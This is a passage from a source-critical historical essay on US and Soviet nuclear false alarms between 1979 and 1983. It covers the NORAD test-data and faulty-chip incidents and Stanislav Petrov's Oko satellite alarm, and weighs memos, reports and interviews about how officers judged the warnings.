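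Brown is the better source on whether anyone ordered a higher alert. He was writing secretly to the President about orders that many people at SAC would have known about, and he admitted the launches that embarrassed his department. He did have an interest in reassuring people, and he ended his report with points to stress to Congress, the press and allies. The State Department's telegram repeats his denial, but it adds little independent support because Pentagon officials had cleared it.

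The milder claims may be compatible with his. Forden and colleagues write that missile crews received a warning and strapped themselves into their chairs, which they could have done without an order to raise the alert. The detail about bombers may come from June 1980, when SAC did send crews to their aircraft to start engines. Writers who treat the false alarms as a group could easily have moved it to November.

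### Brzezinski's telephone call

Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staffer who later headed the CIA, told the story in his 1996 memoir, *From the Shadows*, as he had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He said he would wait for a further call confirming the launch and the targets, and he told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes.

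Odom called back and put the number of missiles at 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

Gates's explanation is that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, which places the call on 9 November. Much else in the story fits that date badly:

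- Pentagon officials told reporters that the alarm had come in the morning and that they had not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press story. "Morning" could include 3 a.m., but the second statement contradicts Gates.
- Odom would have had to make all three calls within the six or eight minutes before the official judgement, although officers at SAC and the NMCC already doubted the warning after one.
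- The screens showed 1,400 missiles. The first figure, 250, is close to the number of submarine missiles on the display, but 2,200 matches nothing known from that day.
- The memo that Odom drafted for Brzezinski to send to Carter on 21 November mentions no such call. In it, Brzezinski passes on Brown's conclusion that the system had been "vindicated".

In 2020 the National Security Archive suggested that the story merges two incidents. The list of Threat Assessment Conferences makes this plausible, because Hart and Goldwater counted only four in 1979 and 1980. Odom told Brzezinski about the 3 October 1979 conference in a memo later that day, so he evidently had not woken Brzezinski for it. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) timed the March conference at 9:32 p.m. Apart from the November conference, that leaves the one on 3 June 1980, when the false warning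 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Odom monitored that night's conference call and described it as "eerie".

The figure of 2,200 would also fit June, when a faulty circuit was putting 2s in place of zeros in the missile counts. Kimball's article now dates the call to 3 June. An earlier version, Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dates it to 9 November.

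But June doesn't fit perfectly either. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts had decided the data was wrong before the NMCC opened its Threat Assessment Conference. If Odom joined only then, he had little reason to tell Brzezinski that thousands of missiles were coming. Odom might have received an earlier call, or the story might have become exaggerated as people retold it. Brzezinski probably received a frightening call one night in this period, and June is the better guess. The claim that he was one minute from calling the President depends on his memory, as Gates recorded it.

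### Who judged the alarm false

Brown praised the people involved "at every level" but did not name them. Officers at SAC and the NMCC spotted the first discrepancies. Members of the conference call reached the judgement together, and NORAD formally assessed that there was no attack. Hart later asked why nobody had informed the President or the Secretary of Defense. Lieutenant General Bruce K. Brown and other NORAD officers answered that their colleagues had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

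These officers refused only in the broad sense, by calling an alarm false and choosing not to involve Carter. Their rules required them to compare sources, and they had a clear answer within about a minute. An officer who disagreed with the others would have had to explain why working satellites and radars had not detected the attack.

Wright adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to be sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive describes relations as already strained, but both say they became much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. Scepticism would have been harder during a confrontation, but the sensor displays would still have been empty.

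If Gates's story is accurate in substance, Brzezinski also held back for a few minutes while he waited for confirmation. But he had already decided that the United States must retaliate and was about to call Carter. He stopped because Odom reported that the other sensors had detected nothing.

### Brezhnev's protest

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter an oral message about the alarm, which Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered on 13 November. Secretary of State Vance (1979) reported this to Carter that evening. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

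Brezhnev was most troubled by press reports that nobody had told Carter or his Secretary of Defense about the warning. He wrote that the world could find itself on the brink of a precipice without the President knowing. American officials considered this a success, because lower-ranking officers had dismissed the warning before it reached a president who would have had only minutes to decide. Both views have some merit. An early call would have given Carter only a doubtful warning. But Brezhnev could not check the officers' judgment, and he pointed out that even when a computer fails, people make the decisions that follow.

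The protest came shortly before NATO was due to decide whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the protest was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and noted that the Soviet news agency TASS was taking the same line. He had drafted a sharp reply, and Defense Department officials wanted to toughen a milder version.

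Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a State Department memo of 16 November 1979 he wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. He thought it unwise to look for hidden political motives in the protest, since Americans would also worry if they learned of a similar Soviet alarm. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and drafted another, which described Soviet concern as understandable and explained that the safeguards had worked.

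Shulman lost, partly because Vance approved the harsher text by accident. On 4 December an American official gave the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviets answered that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

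His worry about complacency soon looked reasonable. Brown had assured Carter in November that the same thing could not happen again, because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records two more cases, the following March, in which test data passed as real. On 5 March a new radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, during a test of the warning satellites, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly after receiving a mistaken instruction.

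A general supervised each test, and the organisers gave users 72 hours' notice of the second. Officers recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. Test data had still entered the live system despite the new precautions, which had however prepared people to recognise it. On 14 March, eight days after the second error, Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" now ruled out a repeat of November's false alarm.

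## May and June 1980: a faulty chip and three false warnings

A failing computer chip at NORAD sent false counts of Soviet missiles to the other American command posts on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, less than seven months after test data had reached NORAD's live screens. On both June dates, bomber crews of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to their aircraft and started the engines. On 3 June an airborne command post also took off in the Pacific. Officers recognised the data as false within minutes, but the 3 June alarm lasted 33 minutes.

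On 7 June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he considered the situation "very serious". His confidence in NORAD's computers had weakened further because the equipment itself had failed this time, whereas November's false alarm had come from a badly run test.

### Zeros that turned into twos

NORAD continuously tested its lines to other posts by sending messages to SAC, the NMCC in the Pentagon, the alternate NMCC in Maryland and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. Hart and Goldwater, the two senators who investigated the failures, explain that these test messages had the same format as the warning of a real attack, except that zeros filled the spaces for the number of missiles.

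A small computer called a multiplexer assembled the messages using results from NORAD's main computers. One of its integrated circuits began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different posts received different errors in different parts of the message. A missile count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and the receiving computers displayed whatever number arrived.

NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the false counts never appeared there. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending out. An officer at SAC who saw 200 missiles and telephoned NORAD would reach someone whose screen was clear and who couldn't see the message that had caused the alarm.

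The GAO, Congress's auditors, blamed the false warnings on insufficient software checks of outgoing messages. A program that compared each message with the data behind it would have caught the 2s, whatever was wrong with the chip. NORAD added such a program only after the June failures.

Engineers from Ford Aerospace identified the chip as the cause, and newspapers emphasized its price of 46 cents. Three laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. The evidence against the chip was still incomplete. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

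The analyst Pavel Podvig (2023) points out in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that stray 2s also can't account for the 9,000 missiles that one post displayed on 28 May, or the six that another displayed on 6 June. In binary, one faulty bit could turn a 0 into a 2, but it would take two to produce a 6 or a 9. The published explanation may understate the fault, or somebody may have written the numbers down wrongly.

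### 28 May and 3 June

For six seconds on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars in the north. The alternate command center's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Both displays cleared before anyone alerted forces. NORAD began a technical investigation, but the fault returned six days later, before anyone had found the cause.

The table gives the sequence for 3 June in Washington time. It draws on Brown's memo, Hart and Goldwater's report, and NORAD's talking paper of 21 July 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*. It largely follows the way Podvig pieced these sources together. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the alarm at about 2:26, a minute later than NORAD does.

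| Time | False data on the screens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 02:21 | NMCC: missiles classed as no threat, for a few seconds | None |
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch (only Hart and Goldwater mention this call) |
| 02:27 | | SAC sent all alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | | NORAD reported all clear |
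| 02:29 | SAC: display cleared at about this time | SAC had the crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 02:37 | NMCC: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 02:39 | NMCC, shortly afterwards: 220 ICBMs, all marked as having already landed | NMCC opened a Missile Display Conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD judged the data false |
| 02:49 | | NMCC raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
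| 02:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
| 02:57 | | The conference ended |
| 02:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

None of the recorded counts is 2,200, the figure in the story of Brzezinski's night-time telephone call.

SAC's senior controller sounded the alarm on his own authority, as his procedures allowed, and SAC's commander later ordered the engines shut off. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off. The New York Times reported that missile crews had also gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had received word, but the Pentagon's summaries don't mention either.

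Two airborne command posts reacted differently. The crew of the President's aircraft at Andrews Air Force Base began to prepare for an emergency launch as soon as they heard of a possible attack by many submarine missiles. According to a Pentagon fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, the threat had disappeared from the NMCC's consoles by the time the aircraft had taxied into position, and the NMCC's senior watch officer told the crew to hold. Podvig places the aircraft's move in the first few minutes, when SAC's display filled and cleared. The NMCC's consoles showed no submarine missiles until 02:37, so the aircraft may have moved later than he thinks.

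The Pacific Command's aircraft, known as Blue Eagle, took off and stayed in the air for several hours. The senators treat its departure as a normal consequence of a Threat Assessment Conference and write that it left after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. But NORAD's chronology puts its departure at 02:51, three minutes before the formal confirmation. Either way, it left more than ten minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The National Security Archive calls the reasons for the launch mysterious, and Podvig suspects that the two aircraft answered to different watch officers.

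### Why the alarm went on after "all clear"

NORAD reported all clear at 02:28, and SAC's crews remained on alert for another 30 minutes. Part of the delay came from the false data appearing at different posts at different times. SAC had its alarm first, and NORAD had answered its officers before the NMCC saw any threatening missiles. The duty officer in the Pentagon got his alarm at 02:37 and NORAD's judgement about three minutes later. The false data also kept returning in new forms. Officers could tell that no attack was under way, but NORAD couldn't see its own outgoing messages, so nobody could explain the numbers or promise that they would stop.

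That doesn't explain the second conference. By NORAD's chronology, the false indications had ended by 02:43. Six minutes later the NMCC's duty officer moved up to a Threat Assessment Conference, although Hart and Goldwater report that every post was by then convinced the data was wrong. They write that he did it "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

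Podvig finds this "way too generous". He asks why, if everyone agreed, the officers couldn't have ended the alarm much earlier, without the first conference and certainly without the second. He suggests that their checklists had no procedure for handling a machine they didn't trust and couldn't explain, and that they didn't feel free to improvise one.

The senators may still be right about what the officer intended. A higher conference brought in senior people and required a formal answer from NORAD, which he could then pass to everyone. But it was a strange way to end a false alarm, because the same procedure set aircraft moving. Blue Eagle took off two minutes after he convened the conference. The conference also produced a new false report at 02:53, when the Atlantic Command said it had signs of submarine missiles. No other post had such signs at that moment.

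*False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a memo to the Secretary of State, gives a much shorter duration of about three minutes for each of the June alarms. Brown says officers needed two or three minutes to recognise the data as false, so Bartholomew may have confused the time they took to reach that judgement with the time it took to end the alert.

### 6 June

After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD told the other posts about the problem, analyzed its recordings and installed a software trap to catch the error if it recurred. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce and trace the fault. The three main command centers kept a secure telephone line open between them, an arrangement called Voice Tell, so that a person could immediately contradict a false display.

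On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the trap failed to catch it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later the NMCC showed six missiles and the alternate center 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC again sounded the alarm that sent its crews to start engines, and the NMCC opened a Missile Display Conference. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the data, and the conference ended four minutes after the alarm began. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC released its crews three minutes after the numbers stopped.

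Nobody opened a Threat Assessment Conference this time. Odom told Brzezinski the same day, in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), that officers had kept the alarm below that level and that the President's aircraft hadn't moved. The GAO's 1981 report lists 6 June as a Threat Assessment Conference, but this must be a mistake, since Odom, NORAD and the senators all disagree with it.

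SAC reacted a second time because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack, and nobody had changed those instructions after 3 June. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo of 13 June, Brown (1980) explained the instructions to Carter. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept armed bombers in the air. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, where missiles could destroy them, so SAC had to raise their alert status on any warning, however unlikely. Brown added that crews often started their engines for practice, and sometimes did so when a Soviet test launch looked unusual.

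Starting engines on a false warning wastes some fuel and sleep, but waiting on a real one could mean losing the bomber force. An officer who ignored warnings while engineers looked for a fault might also have ignored a real one. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to do that.

But the argument is strongest when an officer has no quick way to check. On 6 June SAC had an open line to NORAD and knew the system had produced similar numbers three days before. The false missiles were ICBMs supposedly detected by BMEWS, whose data SAC received only through NORAD, but SAC had its own feed from the infrared satellites, which should have detected 2,000 launches before any radar did. Podvig hopes in vain that somebody thought twice before sounding the klaxon. He also finds no justification for keeping the crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended. The timing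 suggests SAC was waiting for its screens to clear, although NORAD had already told it the screens were wrong.

Soon afterwards the rule changed so that SAC would move its crews only after NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or data arrived directly from the sensors.

### What Hart and Goldwater found

From interviews with Air Force personnel, Hart and Goldwater identified three observations that had led the command posts to call the data false:

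- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different posts were seeing very different numbers.

The first reason to doubt the warnings was the strongest, because the sensors were working and their displays were empty. Brown wrote that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The second required some knowledge of how an attack would develop. A real attack would not grow from two missiles to 200 in eighteen seconds and then vanish, and if 220 warheads had already landed, as reported, there would have been other signs that were hard to miss. The third depended on officers telling each other what they saw, since those at each post could see only their own screens.

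Comparing screens was less reliable than it seemed. Charles Bowsher, head of the GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that the computers at NORAD and the other three posts processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences by 1985. Officers who took disagreement between posts as a sign of a fault could therefore, in principle, have dismissed a real attack.

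The senators also counted how often the posts had to make such judgements.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine Missile Display Conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to almost twelve, an increase the senators don't explain. Possible threats came up once or twice a week in 1979 and two or three times a week in early 1980. Only four events in the period led to a Threat Assessment Conference. In October 1979, a radar picked up a falling rocket body. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, one of them on a course whose possible impact points included North America. The other two events, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, began in NORAD's computers.

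All this practice was of limited use in June. Every routine conference had followed a real physical signal or a change in the sensors, so the officers were used to asking what a sensor had detected. False data from a computer or communication link was rarer. NORAD's spokesmen thought it happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. The machines had produced false information, and "the human part correctly evaluated it". They thought SAC was right to send its crews to their aircraft, because even with the engines running, senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack.

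The senators were less comfortable with what happened after the officers decided that the data was false, when there "seemed to be an air of confusion". They wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They wrote that checklists would be very useful under the pressure of an attack, but asked, without answering, whether anyone could write one for every possible scenario and whether training gave controllers a proper balance between the checklist and their own judgement.

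NORAD changed the line check so that it no longer looked like an attack message, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. An alarm now sounded in the command post whenever a real warning went out. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a number from the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if a chip has turned a 0 into a 2 along the way, the results will almost certainly differ.

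Procedures took longer to settle. On 12 June the Joint Staff sent the major commands a message clarifying the interim rules for missile warnings, and the next day a general held a conference call to make sure everyone understood them. Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen described both steps in his memo *False Missile Alerts* (Department of Defense, 1980). The government declassified the memo in January 2025 but withheld the passage that states what the call made clear.

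The senators found that four Air Force commands shared management of the warning system, and they wanted one commander to control its resources. They also wanted to exempt the system from the normal rules for buying computers, which they blamed for delays and obsolete equipment. The GAO disagreed about the rules. Its auditors found no link between them and the false alarms, which they blamed on procedural errors and weak software. Bowsher's testimony gives some reason to doubt that either explanation led to a quick solution. By 1985 NORAD had dealt with the particular faults of 1979 and 1980, at a cost of over 16 million dollars, but false events still occurred. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987 but now expected them no earlier than 1992.

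### Did the human safeguards work?

Brown went further than the senators. In his memo of 13 June, which suggested answers to questions about the alarms, he recommended telling the public that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. A week earlier he had told Carter that the administration should be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the system with as little publicity as possible. In July he warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

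The record supports a narrower version of his claim. On two separate days, all the posts judged the data false within minutes, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. This doesn't prove that officers will catch every false alert, because the June alerts were easy to recognize as false. The officers' sensors were working and showed nothing, and the false numbers made no sense.

GAO officials later used more alarming language. The 1981 report says that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither gives evidence that the senators missed a step towards launch. The GAO's auditors had gone to NORAD mainly to study how it bought computers, so Hart and Goldwater are better sources on what happened in the command posts.

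Podvig accepts that the officers reached the right answer, but he writes that a person in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers had sensor data that showed no attack, yet they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers. In his view, they followed the checklist too readily because the people who wrote it had assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

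He is too severe about the Missile Display Conferences, which he thinks should never have taken place on either day. The posts held several of these calls every day, and a call was the obvious way to discover that they were looking at different numbers. His criticism of the Threat Assessment Conference and Blue Eagle's take-off on 3 June is much stronger, because both came after officers had called the warning false. On 6 June SAC sounded its alarm before NORAD had given a judgement, but it kept its crews on alert for more than ten minutes after NORAD had dismissed the warning. The officers who called the data false had refused, and their refusal would have prevented a launch order, since leaders would have received no report of an attack. But the procedures still allowed Blue Eagle to take off and SAC to keep its crews on alert.

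Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* as summarised by the National Security Archive, sees the false warnings as symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, and as the kind of accident to expect from complex systems. He objects to the habit of blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. He also argues that luck helped, because officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers or worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the fault or if relations with Moscow had been in crisis.

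The coincidence he describes is plausible. The Soviet training launches from the Kurils came only eleven weeks before 3 June. If the chip had failed during those launches, officers would have seen real missiles on their sensor displays and false ones on the screens fed by NORAD. They could still have noticed the mismatch between four launches and 200, but they would have lost their clearest evidence of a false alarm, an empty sensor display. As for a crisis, relations were already bad after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the officers still judged correctly.

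Sagan also thinks that defence officials were reluctant to learn from these mistakes and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. A White House dispute that July gives his view some support. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, wanted a White House study of accidental nuclear war. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, argued against it. He wrote that the subject belonged in the Pentagon and that a study could start debates about weaknesses in command and communications, "debates we cannot win". He also made a better argument, that the Defense Department had already done a large study and briefed Congress, but in the memo he treats a wider inquiry mainly as a political danger.

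Brown's promise that nothing irreversible would happen also covered only American decisions. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see signs of an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule it out and hoped the Soviets had the same safeguards. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the alerts with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Ambassador Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie replied that human judgement stood between a false signal and any danger of war. That was true of the American officers, but he could not vouch for the Soviet ones.

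Bruce Blair was concerned that safeguards weakened once American war plans included launch under attack. Those safeguards would have mattered if the officers who assessed the warnings had been wrong. The incidents did not test them, because the false warning in June 1980 went no further than those officers. Blair also found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not set off alert measures. That could mean the new checks were working, since SAC had stopped sending crews to their aircraft because of a single display.

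## September 1983: Stanislav Petrov's report of a false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that an American nuclear missile was on its way, and within minutes it reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellites' control centre, told his superiors that the system was at fault. No missiles had left the ground. The sensors had probably picked up sunlight reflected from clouds over Montana.

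Petrov's centre checked the satellites' warnings and passed the valid ones to the main early-warning command centre. He could not launch missiles himself. People much higher up would make any decision to fire, and he could only influence what they believed.

Almost all the evidence about Petrov's actions comes from interviews he gave a decade or more later. His accounts are consistent on the outline of the night but differ on his reasons, and writers who retell the story disagree about whether he reported the alarm at all.

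### How Oko watched for missiles

The Soviets called the system Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Its satellites carried telescopes that detected the infrared light of a burning missile motor. The telescopes couldn't pick out that light against the Earth's surface, so they had to view a rising missile with empty space behind it.

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that a satellite had to view the American missile fields almost edge-on, across the rim of the Earth. Seen from the point where a missile's motor burned out, the satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon. If it were higher, it would see the missile against the ground.

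To get this view, the satellites flew in long, narrow paths called Molniya orbits, which took them from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to about 39,700 and back twice a day. A satellite moves slowest at the far end of such an orbit, so it could keep the missile fields in view for longer. Each satellite still had the right angle for only about six hours a day, so the system needed at least four to watch around the clock.

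Podvig thinks poor Soviet sensors, the explanation Western writers usually give for this arrangement, were only part of the reason. The Soviet military wanted Oko to detect ICBMs launched from American territory and deliberately left out submarine-launched missiles. A satellite stationed high over the United States would also have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet soil.

Oko's designers knew that sunlight could be a problem. They planned for nine satellites, partly so that several could watch the same area and direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would be unlikely to blind them all. The Thule radar, by contrast, went into service in 1960 without anyone having considered how the Moon might affect it.

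Forden and colleagues write that nine Soviet early-warning satellites were in orbit in 1983, but Podvig's list of launches and estimated lifetimes shows only seven working that September, and the number didn't reach the full set of nine until June 1987. Seven were enough for two or more to watch the missile fields during most of the day. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether a second satellite had the fields in view when the alarm began.

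Oko also had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and these charges had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983. The software also had problems. The military nevertheless put the system on combat duty in 1982.

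The satellites sent images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Computers there decided whether a bright point was a missile, and the designers were proud of giving this task to machines instead of people. Smaller telescopes on each satellite gave a wider view of the Earth, which human operators used as an additional check.

### Sunlight over Montana

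Forden and colleagues worked out where the satellite and the Sun were at the time of the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, above northern Europe, where it was dark. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, was in daylight at the edge of the Earth as seen from the satellite. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have continued to the Sun.

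Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches a distant satellite. The shallow viewing angle reduced that light further, because the light travelled a long way through the atmosphere, which absorbs infrared. The designers had counted on this absorption.

High clouds weakened the protection because they lie above much of the absorbing air. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun could also line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that the clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors, sending many times more light towards the telescope than they would have by scattering it. As different clouds began to reflect the Sun, the computer counted one launch after another.

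This explains both the false launches and their number, but Forden and colleagues call it a guess. They calculated the positions of the Sun and the satellite but did not show that there were high clouds over Malmstrom that day. In his own history, Podvig, one of those colleagues, blames software that couldn't properly handle reflections from the Sun. The two explanations are compatible, since a stray reflection became a missile warning only because the program failed to reject it.

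One semi-official Russian history of the country's missile and space defences dates the episode to July 1983, but Petrov and most later writers date it to September. The equinox explanation also favours September, though it can't settle the question because the Sun's position was calculated using the September date.

### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was 44 and knew the system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time improving Oko's software. He regularly took 12-hour shifts in the control centre to follow how it performed.

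September 1983 was a tense month. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and NATO was preparing the exercise Able Archer 83 for later that autumn.

Petrov gave one of his fullest accounts in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He recalled that the siren went off and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". He sat still for a few seconds. The computer rated the alert at its highest level of reliability. About a minute later, the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

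Petrov told the Associated Press that he stood up and saw his team looking at him in confusion. They were close to panic, and he thought that if panic set in, "it's all over" (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

A second group of specialists told Petrov they had registered no missiles. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, but Oko's satellites carried telescopes, not radar, so these specialists were probably the people who watched the auxiliary images. Petrov said they were only a support service and that his instructions required him to base his decision on the computer's readings.

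He then telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, he realised that nothing had happened and that he would already have known about a real strike. If a missile's flight took half an hour, this timing would fit a call about seven minutes after the first alarm, but the interviews don't include the time of the call.

### Whether he reported it, and whether he broke the rules

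The BBC article contradicts itself about the telephone call. It first says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later describes him calling headquarters. Other retellings also disagree. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, writes that he had orders to pass the warning up and didn't. An obituary, *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, also says he didn't tell his superiors about the detected missiles. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says he reported a false alarm.

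Much of this disagreement probably comes from loose wording. Petrov never reported an attack, so a writer can truthfully say that he didn't pass on the warning. But in both the 2013 and 2015 interviews, he said he told his superiors that the system was wrong. His own testimony is better evidence than a one-line summary in an obituary, and no other witness denies that he made the call.

The warning might have reached Petrov's superiors even if he had said nothing. Russia Matters reports that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, the Soviet armed forces' central command. Forden and colleagues, more cautiously, consider this possible because Petrov seems to have remembered the General Staff calling him for information. If the alerts did go through, officers above him already knew that a computer had reported five missiles and rated the warning highly reliable. His call would then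 have given them a reason to doubt the computer's assessment, which was otherwise all they had.

The BBC also calls his decision "a breach of his instructions, a dereliction of duty". But according to the same article, the decision rested with the duty officer, and no rule limited how long he could think before reporting. Forden and colleagues describe the centre's task as validating warnings, which must include finding some invalid.

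If Petrov's instructions required him to follow the computer, he departed from them when he gave weight to anything else. Nobody can rule this out without the text of the instructions. But the investigators who questioned him afterwards are not known to have accused him of it, although by his account they were looking for someone to blame. They reprimanded him over his paperwork. A charge of disobedience would have suited their purpose much better if they could have supported it, unless they feared it would draw attention to Oko's failure.

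### His reasons and his doubts

Petrov gave different reasons in different interviews. Hoffman's 1999 Washington Post article took its title from Petrov's remark about a feeling in his gut, and later writers often repeat the remark. The table compares the reasons in retellings of his earlier interviews with those in the two later interviews.

| | Earlier interviews, as retold by Russia Matters and RFE/RL | BBC, 2013 | Los Angeles Times, 2015 |
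|---|---|---|---|
| A real attack would involve far more than five missiles | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Ground radar showed nothing | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| He distrusted the satellites | Yes, because they were new | Not mentioned | Yes, compared with radar |
| Operators had seen no missiles | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The alert was suspiciously strong | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
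| How sure he was | "A funny feeling in my gut" | 50-50 | "Only 50/50" |

These differences make it hard to tell which reason mattered most to Petrov at the time. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* gives the small number of missiles as his main reason, but that reason appears in neither of the later interviews. The differences don't show that he changed his story, because journalists choose what to print and a person can have several reasons for the same decision.

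Some of the reasons were also stronger than others in the first few minutes. Ground radar could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which, according to Forden and colleagues, gave at most about 15 minutes' warning. Even in a real attack, the radar screens would have been empty for roughly the first quarter of an hour. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had 10 minutes to decide. Within that time, the empty screens were almost no evidence of a false alarm, though they became strong evidence during the wait after his call. Petrov or his interviewers may have merged what he knew when he made the call with what he learned afterwards.

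Petrov knew how many missiles the system was reporting from the first alarm, when it showed only one. Instructors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive. Each new alarm made the situation look a little more threatening, but even five missiles were far fewer than he had learned to expect.

Petrov's most unusual reason for doubting the alarm was the strength of the alert. He told the BBC that a detected target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could have done so under the circumstances. A real launch should also pass the checks, so a high rating suggests a fault only to someone who knows that real launches normally look less clear. Petrov may have known this. Podvig thinks the satellites were probably observing American test launches from Vandenberg in California until 1981, which would have given Oko's engineers real examples for comparison.

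The operators' report was useful but limited. They used different telescopes from the one that fed the computer, so a false signal in that one would not necessarily have appeared in the others. But the telescopes all seem to have viewed Montana from much the same angle, and nobody has explained how reliably the operators could have spotted a real launch.

Petrov put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50 in both later interviews, and told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure the alarm was false. He was recalling these odds after thirty years, and he probably did not calculate any that night. But if they are roughly right, he told headquarters that there was a malfunction when he believed only that there might well be one.

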